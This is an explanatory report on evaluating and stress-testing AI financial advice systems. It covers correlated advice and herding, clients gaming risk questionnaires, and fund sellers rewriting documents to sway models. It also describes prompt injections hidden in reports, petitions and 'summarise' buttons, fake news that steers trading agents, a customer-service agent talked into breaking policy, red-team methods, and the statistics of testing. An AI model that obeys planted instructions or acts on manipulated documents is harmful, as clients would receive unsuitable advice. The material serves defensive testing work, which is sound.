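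### The same advice to many clients

Consistent advice is good for each client, but it can cause problems for markets when one model advises a very large number of clients. Suppose 100,000 clients have £40,000 each, £4 billion in total, and bad economic news changes the recommended percentage in shares by about 5 points per client. If the changes are independent, with some up and some down, they nearly cancel out and the net flow is typically about £630,000. If the model recommends that every client cut shares by 5 points, clients sell £200 million.

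Mills warns that firms that use similar models to recommend investments could amplify market movements in this way, or narrow the range of results consumers get. Supervisors who look at one firm at a time would not see either effect, since each firm's advice could be suitable for each of its clients.

There is some evidence that models think alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a share being cheap or expensive. What remained was correlated between models, and more strongly so between more capable ones. Whether the same company had made both models made no significant difference, although seven models are a small sample. If *σ²* is the variance of one decision-maker and *ρ* the average correlation between them, the variance of the average of *N*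 decisions is

*(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²*

Adding decision-makers shrinks the first part of the variance but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the second part was about half the variance of a single model. If the same held for the 100,000 clients, the typical net flow would be about £140 million.

Correlated behaviour is not always harmful. When Ross and colleagues put models into a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value than they did with random traders alone. The researchers then added eight comments to every model's input, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test was closer to coordinated deception than to ordinary bad news.

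*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which each trader received a private clue and could see what others had done. Models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. This is good evidence that models imitate others less than people do, but weaker evidence about advice, because 100,000 clients of one model can all receive the same recommendation without copying anyone.

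Personalised advice could reduce herding, according to the Bank of England as reported in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. Newer models do not necessarily personalise more. The portfolios for two of Ross and Lo's invented clients overlapped by an average of 0.26 with GPT-4o and 0.36 with GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical portfolios. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, one older model put 31.57% of all the money into Apple.

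Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the most detailed estimate of the damage, based on a simulated market in which AI agents manage many clients' portfolios and trade for them. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Most of the selling came from automatic rules, such as one that halves a client's investments after a 15% loss, rather than from shared models. Spreading clients across more model suppliers had almost no effect.

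That last result depends partly on how Kohli built the simulation. The models' opinions could shift a portfolio only slightly from its standard mix, while the automatic rules could halve it. The simulation did not cover a chatbot that told every frightened client to sell, so shared models may matter more for advice than they did in the simulation.

So far, the risk lies mostly in the future. In April, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) told Parliament in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).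 The Bank is working with other central banks on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios, partly to find out what makes the agents act alike.

A firm should not respond by making its advice less consistent, because random noise in the models' opinions made matters worse in Kohli's simulation. Three measures together cut the agents' effect on the worst market falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients: varying the levels at which automatic rules sell, spreading trades over several days, and pausing when agents made up too much of the trading. Varying the levels is awkward for a firm that has to treat similar clients alike, since it would have to explain why it sold one client's shares after a 14% loss and another's only after 16%. Spreading every client's trades over several days is easier to defend, but in the simulation it worked mainly on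 rules that sell after a loss and less on those that sell when prices become volatile.

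## Inputs meant to mislead the system

Some people write inputs to fool an advice system. Suppose the pension provider's system gives suitable advice on 99% of ordinary messages. Clients sending ordinary messages will then get bad advice about 100 times in every 10,000. But someone who wants a particular answer can keep trying until the system gives it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. That person can then reuse the successful message or share it. A worst-case test therefore searches for the input on which the system performs worst, instead of averaging over typical messages and honest rewordings of them.

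### Clients who want a different answer

A client may distort her answers to get a risky product that the firm would otherwise refuse to sell her. The best evidence comes from ordinary questionnaires. *Binance Australia Derivatives ordered to pay $10 million penalty for onboarding failures* (2026), from the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), describes one case. Clients who wanted the crypto firm to treat them as sophisticated investors, a status with fewer protections, could retake a multiple-choice quiz until they passed. Over nine months the firm wrongly classified 524 retail clients, 460 of them as sophisticated investors. The 524 lost A$8.66 million and paid A$3.89 million in fees, which together come to about A$24,000 each.

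Unlimited attempts make almost any quiz useless. A client with a 5% chance of passing by guessing has about a 10% chance of passing within two attempts and about a 92% chance within 50.

Some firms help their clients cheat on questionnaires. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) reviewed 52 firms that issue contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, usually with borrowed money. Some of the firms' questionnaires prompted clients to change their answers, which, ASIC noted, "doesn't change their circumstances". After the review, 44 firms improved their questionnaires, typically by rejecting clients at once for certain answers, making them wait before reapplying, and allowing no more than two attempts at a quiz. In checks between March and June, ASIC (2026) still found online brokers that allowed repeated or unlimited attempts. In the UK, an FCA discussion paper (2025) reported evidence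 that people had coached consumers to certify themselves as sophisticated investors without meeting the criteria.

Chatbots could make coaching and repeated attempts easier. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) points out that loan applicants may ask a chatbot how to improve their profiles. A client of an advice system can also start a new conversation after each refusal and change one answer. Ross and Lo found that changing the stated risk tolerance can greatly affect GPT-4o's output. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* cites a study in which a self-interested user persuaded a customer-service agent to grant an exception its policy forbade.

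A firm can test whether a client could mislead the system by having someone play the same client over several conversations, change one answer after each refusal, and count the attempts before the system recommends shares. The system should compare each new answer with the earlier ones and with the firm's records. ASIC found that firms often failed to use income and savings data they had already collected for money-laundering checks.

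Firms can't determine from records how much risk a client is willing to take, and Bakshi and colleagues regard this as hers to state. They suggest that firms average a returning client's answers over time to smooth out careless ones. This would also limit the effect of an answer chosen to get particular advice. If she rated her risk tolerance 1 out of 4 twice and now rates it 4, the average is 2. However, an honest change of mind would also take time to affect her advice.

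### Sellers who write for the model

The pension provider's search program reads documents written by fund companies, which want the system to recommend their funds. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured the effect of this kind of influence on recommendations of consumer goods such as headphones and baby monitors. For each of 600 shopping requests, they gave AI models a shortlist of products with documents about each. They then rewrote one document to favour a product that fitted the request badly, for example by leaving out a drawback.

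With the most effective of the 22 rewriting styles, the bad product reached the model's top three 83.2 percentage points more often. The share of recommendations that broke one of the shopper's firm requirements rose by up to 63.8 percentage points. Both figures are maximums, so typical effects were presumably smaller. One biased document was enough to produce these effects, even though the others remained truthful.

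*E-GEO* (2025) found less cause for concern than *SafeGEO*. With a simple defence in place, the models that ranked products rewarded better content, such as concrete facts in an easy-to-compare layout, rather than manipulation. The results may differ partly because *SafeGEO* always promoted a product that was wrong for the shopper. A fair test also needs a truthful rewrite for comparison, which Wen and colleagues included, because a firm shouldn't penalise a fund company for writing clearly.

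To test an advice system, the tester could write two factsheets for a fund that locks money up for five years, one that states this restriction prominently and one that mentions it only in passing. If the client needs her money in three years, the system should reject the fund both times.

Some businesses already write text to influence AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reported that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) described web buttons that offer to summarise a page but also tell the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than hackers and some of them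 in finance. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked, and Microsoft said the effect varied between assistants and over time.

### Planted instructions and false reports

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on AI in finance, gives the highest risk priority to attacks that reach a model through reports or web pages, because the attacker doesn't have to contact the system directly.

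There are already examples in professional documents. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes prompts hidden from human readers in a published report on bank deposits, which a researcher noticed when he converted the file to plain text. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers for hiding text in a petition, which Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* calls the first reported sanction of its kind. Neither case involved an advice firm, so they are evidence that people use the method, but not of how often it would work against such a firm.

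False information can mislead an AI model more effectively than planted instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested AI trading agents on about 10,000 decisions covering 15 American shares. Instructions meant to override the agents' rules changed 14% of decisions, while invented news changed 62%. They argue that a trading agent's job is to act on news, so acting on a false report breaks none of its rules. The same false claim could succeed every time or never, depending on how credible it was made to look.

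The main agent in these tests was a simple program built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The measure also counted any change in the trade, including its size, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 62%. An advice system that relies on the firm's own library would see much less unverified news than a trading agent, though one that searches the open web would be more exposed. In a personal experiment, BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's search summaries to spread falsehoods, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

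### How defenders look for failures

In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker. The firm gives them a goal, such as making the system recommend shares for money the example client has set aside for a house, and they pursue it through messages, uploaded files or documents in the library. They record how many attempts and hours each success took. The firm has to define in advance what counts as a failure by the system, since a reply can be harmful even if it contains the usual warnings. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests on financial crime and misconduct, includes unsuitable recommendations, and in its examples a standard disclaimer is not enough to make a misleading recommendation safe.

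Software can search for inputs that cause failures much faster than people can. A program writes many test inputs, runs them through the system, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, and varies them. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) does something similar for trading agents, using invented financial misinformation. Wang and Saxena report that it succeeded in 26.67% of cases on Bitcoin data. Their own invented news did better without such refinement, but the two experiments used different agents and markets, so this is weak evidence about which method is stronger.

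Testers should attack the whole system, including its filters and its memory. *TradeTrap* (2025) criticised earlier tests in finance for using fixed, text-only exchanges, which don't show how a false input spreads through an agent's later steps. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) presented a stronger attack on the complete defended system, which lowered earlier estimates of robustness. Any worst-case test can overestimate robustness, because a search that finds no failures may have been too weak to find them. The firm also needs new attacks after each repair. If it blocks the 50 attacks that its testers found and then reruns the same 50, it will get a perfect score but learn little about whether other attacks would succeed.

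### Checking documents before the model reads them

Software can detect hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with the text the model would receive. It can also remove sentences that address an AI model, and check a fund's charges and withdrawal terms against a separate source. Wen and colleagues tested another defence, in which the model had to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. This reduced the promotion of bad products by up to 39.2 percentage points, compared with up to 15.1 for a warning in the instructions, but neither defence brought the results back to normal.

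Checking the text alone can't reliably distinguish a false news report from a true one that reads the same. Wang and Saxena argue that a defender must also know where the report came from or consider the agent's current position in the market. Even when several agents debated the decision, invented news still succeeded 74% of the time. For advice, it would be safer to take important facts only from sources the firm has approved.

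Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the provider adds 10,000 documents to its library in a year and somebody has tampered with 10 of them. A check that catches 90% of the bad documents and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones would flag 9 bad documents and about 200 good ones. Staff can review that many documents in a year, but they could not review every web page that a chatbot reads during a conversation.

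### What a mathematical guarantee proves

A proof could in principle end the search for failures by showing that no change of a certain kind can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing makes such proofs possible by running the model on many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. Researchers developed it mainly for images, but one version for text hides random words.

Suppose a client's message has 20 words and the system has to choose between savings and shares. The software runs the model on many copies of the message, each showing only 4 of the words in their original places, and counts each answer as a vote. Suppose savings gets 90% of the votes. If an attacker replaces one word, that word is visible in only 20% of the copies (4 out of 20). The model's answers to the other 80% stay the same, provided it always answers identical copies in the same way. Savings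 therefore still gets at least 70% of the votes.

For a message of *L* words with *k* visible in each copy, replacing *r* words can affect at most this share of the copies:

*1 − C(L − r, k) / C(L, k)*

*C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Replacing two words can affect about 37% of the copies, so savings still has a majority of at least 53%. Replacing three can affect about 51%, and the guarantee no longer holds. There are only 4,845 ways to show 4 words out of 20, so a computer could run them all. Longer messages have too many combinations, so the software runs a random sample, and the guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

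The guarantee makes the advice worse, because a model given only 4 words out of 20 will often lack the amount or the date. If each copy showed 10 words, one replaced word could affect half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would provide no guarantee.

The bigger problem is that the proof limits how many words can change, regardless of what they mean. Replacing "three years" with "thirty years" changes only one word, but it should change the advice. A guarantee that no single word can alter the answer would force the system to give the same advice for both. *CluCERT* (2025) is designed to reduce this conflict by keeping only the noisy copies that preserve the meaning, and it targets small changes such as synonyms. A client can also say the same thing in 20 completely different words, far more than the two that the proof covers, and she has even more freedom over a conversation of ten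 messages. If she lies about the date from the start, the proof doesn't help because there is no original message to protect.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) proves guarantees only for the image part of a prompt, and concludes that a general extension to text "will require new conceptual and algorithmic advances". A firm might use the method on scanned documents, where tiny pixel changes shouldn't alter what the software reads, but the method would not detect a convincing forgery.

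A fixed rule, such as the five-year block on shares, gives a more useful guarantee for advice. If the client picks her date from a menu, no wording in the conversation can get past the rule, though she can still pick the wrong date.

### How much one failure should count

Respondents to the FCA disagreed about how much to focus on worst cases. According to the FCA's summary, a significant number wanted the regulator to emphasise rigorous stress-testing, including tests with unexpected or hostile inputs. Many said that all AI models have weaknesses that tests miss and that adversaries may be able to exploit. Some wanted the live tests to prioritise malicious actors and financial crime. Others complained that, without clear guidelines, firms' internal approval processes can focus too much on worst-case scenarios. One firm said that people expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly perfect,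 even when its expected results are better than a human could reasonably achieve.

Of the 67 responses, 52 came from organisations that the FCA doesn't regulate, including consultancies and AI specialists. Some of them presumably sell such tests, which is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm, though they could still be right.

Few systems built on language models would meet Freiesleben and Grote's strict definition of robustness, because a determined tester can nearly always find a failure. Human advisers would not meet it either, since clients can lie to them. But rare failures still matter, because an attacker needs only one that works repeatedly. It is therefore more useful to know what it would take to cause each failure, and whom it would hurt, than to know how many there are, as these invented results from a red-team exercise illustrate.

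| Failure | Attempts needed | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The client changes her date after a refusal and gets shares | 2 | That client |
| A misleading factsheet gets an unsuitable fund recommended | 40 | Every client whose search finds the factsheet |
| A long string of meaningless characters gets shares recommended | 20,000 | Whoever sends it |

The factsheet should stop the launch. If the system handles 10,000 conversations a day and retrieves the factsheet in 5% of them, up to 500 clients a day could receive advice that benefits the seller. The changed date is also serious, because almost anyone could change a date, and the firm still has to give suitable advice to clients who are careless or overconfident. The meaningless string matters much less if clients have to type it themselves. If someone could place it in a document that the system reads, it would be as dangerous as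 the factsheet.

It is reasonable to compare failures by the effort needed to cause them, but that effort changes over time. An attack that takes 20,000 attempts to find today may take far fewer with better software, and once someone publishes it, everyone else needs only one attempt.

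## How much testing is enough

No test can find every failure, so a firm has to decide when its system is good enough to launch. Respondents told the FCA in 2025 that this decision can be subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a system needed 95%. Technical teams often compare a system with the human process it would replace, so respondents also asked whether it had to match people or do much better. They said firms' risk and legal committees know how to judge privacy and security, but accuracy is less well defined.

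### What a score can show

Suppose the pension provider runs its system on 200 cases, and advisers judge 180 of the recommendations suitable. The score is 90%, but a different 200 cases would probably have given a slightly different one. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

*√(p(1 − p) / n)*

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of cases. Here it is about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so this one is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The system could really be right 86% or 94% of the time.

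A firm that ignores sampling error can easily launch a system that falls below its own standard. If the pass mark is 90%, a system that is right 88% of the time will pass a 200-case test more than one time in five. If the firm draws five fresh sets of cases and reports the best score, the chance of passing rises to about 70%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 90%, the firm should require at least 188 right answers out of 200 (94%).

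Comparing two versions takes more cases because both scores are uncertain. If the versions are really right 90% and 95% of the time, the number of cases that each one needs is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

which comes to about 430. The 7.85 reflects two choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 98% from 99% in the same way takes about 2,300 cases per version, so the better the systems get, the harder it is to tell them apart.

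Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. If the new version fixes 6% of the cases and breaks 1%, about 220 cases are enough to detect the improvement. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and lets the tester specify how often the same cases are hard for both models. It cites earlier research that found that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

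### Failures too rare to see

The standard error is useless when a system makes no mistakes in the test, because the formula then gives zero, even though 200 right answers, for example, would not prove the system perfect. The formula depends on an approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

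The number of test cases determines how bad a system could plausibly be and still get a perfect score. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent cases without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a firm that gives one recommendation to each of 100,000 clients, that still allows up to about 1,000 bad recommendations.

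If no test case fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that fewer than one client in 1,000 gets bad advice therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. If an adviser needs 15 minutes to judge each case, 3,000 cases take 750 hours. Respondents told the FCA that validating each model was already costly, partly because of the computing.

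Firms can cut the cost by writing 30 clients and having software produce ten versions of each, but the 300 cases are then no longer independent. A system that handles one version of a client well will probably handle the other nine well too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *m* is the number of versions per client and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same client. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 cases are worth about 55. The limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%, or roughly 5,000 of the 100,000 clients. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, quantified this problem for tests of language models, and *evalci* corrects for it, since a tester who treats repeated samples as independent will understate the error.

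If the system never fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results and has to assume a value. The limit is 1% if the correlation is 0 and nearly 10% if it is 1, because the 300 cases then count as only 30 independent cases. Testing more clients with fewer versions each would use the same effort better. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, 100 clients with three versions each count as 150 independent cases, which gives a limit of about 2%.

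Even these limits hold only if the test cases resemble the clients the system will serve. If the firm's staff invented the 30 clients and gave none of them an irregular income, the test provides no evidence about how the system handles people with irregular incomes.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong

These calculations assume that someone can tell a suitable recommendation from an unsuitable one. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, had two people grade the same answers. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, was 0.98 on compliance, 0.96 on accuracy and 0.74 on personalisation. To earn the top mark for personalisation, an answer had to use at least three facts about the client and show clearly that those facts changed the advice. People seem to agree readily on whether an answer breaks a rule, but less on whether it fits the client, which is closer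 to the legal test of suitability.

An answer's rating can depend more on which expert gives it than on the quality of the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated how well AI models analysed company reports, and the ratings varied more between experts than between the items they rated. If a strict adviser marks the old version of a system and a lenient one marks the new version, the new version can look better even if it isn't. The same advisers should therefore mark both, without knowing which version wrote which answer.

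Suppose two advisers mark the provider's 200 cases. They both call 172 recommendations suitable and 12 unsuitable, and disagree about the other 16. The score is 86% if the disputed cases count as failures and 94% if they don't. That range is as wide as the uncertainty from testing only 200 cases, but adding more cases won't shrink the range. A third adviser can settle the disputes, though the firm should still report how many there were.

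Firms will want to use a second AI model to mark answers because it is much cheaper. The AI grader in *ShiJianBench* agreed with the settled human marks at 0.80 on compliance, 0.77 on accuracy and 0.75 on personalisation. Its agreement on personalisation is about as good as that between two people, but it is clearly worse on compliance, where the two people almost never disagreed. These figures probably overstate the grader's agreement, because the researchers refined its instructions on the same answers they used to measure it.

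In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI graders and 15 people, five of them finance professionals, each chose the better of two pieces of personalised advice. The AI graders and the people agreed 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With only 150 human judgements, that figure is uncertain by at least 6 percentage points either way. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether either is suitable.

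An AI grader's false alarms can swamp the failures that it is supposed to count. Suppose it flags 80% of unsuitable answers, but also 5% of suitable ones. If 2% of the system's answers are unsuitable, the grader flags 6.5% of them, and the firm may conclude that its system is three times as bad as it is. If the firm knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

*true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

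The corrected failure rate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. But when failures are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the real false alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.7%.

It is therefore safer to use the AI grader to select answers for advisers to review. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 650, and advisers would find 160 real failures among them. The grader would miss another 40 failures, so advisers would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 300 would contain about one of the missed failures. If the grader and the advice system use the same underlying model, the grader may miss more, because both could have learned the same errors, such as a wrong tax limit.

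Waiting for results avoids the need for graders but brings other problems. Respondents told the FCA that it is inherently difficult to simulate real conditions well enough to predict long-term effects. Real outcomes also provide less evidence than the number of clients suggests. If the firm wrongly puts 1,000 clients' house deposits into shares in the same month, nearly all of them will gain or nearly all will lose, so their results are closer to one observation than to 1,000. If the market rises, the firm's records will show satisfied clients despite its mistake.

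### Errors that cost more than others

A system that scores 95% can be worse than one that scores 90% if its mistakes are more serious. Suppose two systems each advise 1,000 clients like the example client, who has card debt and a house to buy, and the firm assigns a cost to each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Assumed cost | System scoring 90% | System scoring 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers a simple case to an adviser | £20 of time | 95 | 10 |
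| Leaves the card unpaid for a year | £1,200 | 4 | 20 |
| Puts the £34,000 house deposit in shares | £10,200 if shares fall 30% | 1 | 20 |
| Total cost | | £16,900 | £228,200 |

The system with half as many mistakes does more than 13 times as much damage. This result depends on the chosen costs, which people could reasonably disagree about. For example, shares may not fall, so the firm might count only a tenth of the £10,200. The system scoring 95% would still cost nearly six times as much as the other. A firm should try several plausible sets of costs and rely on the ranking only if it holds for most of them.

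Costs in pounds also don't reflect how wealthy the client is. Losing £10,200 hurts a client with £40,000 far more than one with £400,000. And advice can be unsuitable even if its expected loss is small.

The most harmful mistakes are usually the rarest, which makes them hard to count. A system that puts one in every 1,000 house deposits into shares has about an 82% chance of handling 200 deposits without making that mistake. A few respondents told the FCA that unlikely, high-impact events are difficult to test for. The firm can partly compensate by testing many more clients who need their money soon than it expects to serve, and then weighting the results to match its real mix of clients. This makes the estimate more precise for those clients but less precise for everyone else.

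### Clients hidden by the average

An overall score can also hide poor results for one group of clients. If 90% of clients get suitable advice 97% of the time and the other 10%, who are self-employed, get it 77% of the time, the average is 95%, even though the self-employed clients are more than seven times as likely to get unsuitable advice.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) warns that AI systems may work systematically worse for people with complex or unusual finances. AI could then widen access to advice while giving these people worse advice. Targeted support carries a similar risk, because its suggestions rely on assumptions about what suits people with shared characteristics. The society wants firms to be open about how they form the groups and how much the right suggestion varies within each one. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right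 Way* (2026), the FCA considers it good practice to test outcomes across customer groups, including vulnerable customers.

A random sample of 200 cases would include only about 20 self-employed clients. If 15 of them got suitable advice, the true rate could be from about 53% to 89%. To measure each group's rate as precisely as the overall rate, the firm needs about 200 cases from each group, or 2,000 for ten groups.

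Testing ten groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many pairs of names does. Even if the system serves all ten equally well, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% at the usual 5% level. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* uses for comparisons between models, reduces this risk. The tester ranks the results from the strongest evidence of a difference to the weakest, then tests the first at a level of 5% divided by 10, the next at 5% divided by 9, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant at its level.

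The stricter levels also make it easier to miss a group that gets worse advice, which is probably the more serious error for a firm responsible for clients. It would make more sense to test a group again on fresh cases after any suspicious result, and to keep the strict procedure for claims that one system is better than another.

### The reviewer as part of the system

If an adviser approves every draft, the advice clients receive depends on both the model and the adviser, so the firm has to measure both. Suppose 5% of drafts are bad and advisers catch 60% of those. Then 2% of clients get bad advice, or about 3% if advisers also introduce a mistake into 1% of the good drafts. Testing the model alone would give 5%, which is too high, while assuming that advisers catch every mistake would give zero.

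The catch rate may also fall as the model improves. Suppose only 1% of a new version's drafts are bad. Reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking carefully and catch only 20% of the bad drafts. Bad advice then reaches 0.8% of clients, which is better than before but twice the 0.4% the firm would expect if it still assumed a 60% catch rate.

The FCA has seen signs of this complacency. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA warned in its October 2026 report on good and poor practice that firms can rely too much on manual review, which gives them a false sense of comfort, and that oversight can turn into box-ticking. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm relying on people to step in should consider whether it needs to change the model, or how it uses it, instead.

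These are a regulator's observations of firms, not measurements, so they don't give a catch rate. Clients are an even weaker safeguard, because volunteers in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment rated uninformed advisers almost as highly as informed ones.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting drafts with known mistakes among the real ones, and removing them before they reach clients. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. If 5% of drafts are bad, between 1.4% and 2.7% of clients would then get bad advice. The planted mistakes should include omissions, such as a letter that never mentions the client's house purchase, because a missing fact is much harder to spot than a wrong figure. The firm should run the test during its busiest weeks, when reviewers have the least time.

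### Matching a human or beating one

A firm could compare the system with human advisers instead of choosing a percentage, but somebody would have to measure the advisers first. The little evidence available suggests that they are far from perfect. For example, the human expert in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment got 15% of investors' preferences wrong. A firm would need to know how often human advice is unsuitable, which that figure doesn't measure.

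For a fair comparison, the firm would give advisers and the system the same cases and have other advisers mark the answers without knowing which came from the system. Software may need to rewrite all the answers in the same style, since the markers could otherwise recognise the AI's prose.

The firm would also have to define "as good as". Finding no difference in a small test proves little, because such a test would rarely detect one. Medical researchers deal with this by choosing a margin in advance and testing whether a new treatment is worse by more than that margin. If the advisers and the system both have a true accuracy of 92% and the margin is 3 points, the firm needs about 1,000 cases from each for an 80% chance of showing that the system is not worse by more than the margin. Few firms could afford to have advisers write and mark that many.

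There is a good argument for holding AI to a higher standard than people. If 200 advisers each give bad advice to 2% of clients, their mistakes will probably vary. A single system with the same error rate could fail every client who has, say, two small pensions and an overseas income. Those clients would have no chance of getting good advice from the firm. But once a firm finds such a fault in its software, it can fix it for every client, which is much easier than changing the habits of 200 advisers.

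The comparison also depends on what clients would do without the system. The large majority of British adults get no regulated advice, and their alternative is often no help at all or a general chatbot. If a firm withholds a system that is slightly worse than a good adviser, those people may be worse off. This is a strong argument for cheap services such as targeted support. The argument is weaker when the firm plans to replace advisers whom clients already have, and then the system should at least match them. In either case, a firm cannot defend unsuitable advice to a particular client by showing that its system gives better advice than a human on average.

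### What statisticians recommend

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Response to Financial Conduct Authority Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) complains that AI developers rarely report uncertainty intervals and that people often misunderstand them. It argues that nobody can properly quantify the risk without intervals, because choosing different test data or slightly altering the model can change its performance substantially.

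The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that regulators adopt a common statistical framework, which would require estimates of uncertainty, separate results for subgroups and tests of robustness. For any high-stakes use, it also recommends an explicit check on whether the data a system receives resembles the data it learned from, with evidence of how the system performs when the two differ. A firm that buys its model would struggle to make that check because, as the society notes, the training data for modern models generally has no public description. The firm could, however, compare its clients with its own test cases.

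In its July 2026 paper, the Royal Statistical Society argues that firms often have little incentive to produce evidence that might reveal harm, and that regulators should have the power to require it. The FCA could then order a firm to test its system on self-employed clients even without records showing a problem. The society also wants a part of government to take responsibility for uses of AI that no regulator covers, and regulators to have their own statisticians or a shared pool of them.

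The society doesn't expect the FCA to examine every firm's system. It says regulators should instead give firms guidance that lets them check at least three things: that tests reflect the system's actual use, that the policy decisions guiding its behaviour can be audited, and that there is a set method for showing that a replacement model is as good as the old one before it goes live. The last check would be particularly useful for firms that buy their models, because suppliers replace them often. The society's members would benefit from more statistical work, but the calculations above suggest it is right that the work is needed.

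### A single pass mark

A regulator could end much of the uncertainty by setting a pass mark, such as 95%. Firms would know what to aim for, the public could compare them, and no firm could choose an easier standard than others or set its pass mark after seeing its score. The Royal Statistical Society argues that judgements of AI quality become subjective without statistical evaluation. It says that consistent measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability could even be combined into one score, with statistical tests supplying objective thresholds. Some respondents to the FCA wanted it to develop standard benchmarks and publish the range of results that firms get for similar uses, because firms would trust a benchmark that came through the regulator.

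A statistical test can show whether a system is right more than 95% of the time, but not whether 95% is acceptable. That depends on how much harm the mistakes do and what clients would get otherwise, and somebody has to make and defend those judgements. The society's own paper warns that a single accuracy figure without measures of uncertainty or robustness can mislead.

A fixed number would also be easy to game. Suppose a system gives suitable advice in 99% of simple cases and 80% of complicated ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 89.5% and fails. If 80% of the test cases are simple, it scores 95.2% and passes. The regulator would have to specify the test cases as well as the pass mark, and firms would then adjust their systems to those cases. In 2025 the Royal Statistical Society warned that developers across the industry may overfit to a small number of public tests,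 doing well on those tests but not elsewhere.

The FCA has not so far set a common numerical threshold. Its October 2026 report covers thresholds but creates no new requirements, and the FCA thinks no one approach suits every firm, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). In the FCA's live tests, firms monitor each system against the risks and measures they identified for it beforehand, as its *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* explains. That suits the variety of systems, but makes it hard to tell a safe system from one that only met undemanding measures.

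Many respondents to the FCA preferred thresholds that depend on how critical a decision is and how much autonomy the system has. An assistant that drafts letters for an adviser would have to meet a lower standard than an agent that moves savings by itself. This seems better than a single threshold for every system, and there could also be a separate limit for each serious kind of mistake. The limit should apply to the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, not the observed rate, so that a firm can't pass by testing fewer cases. The limit should also be met for each large group of clients.

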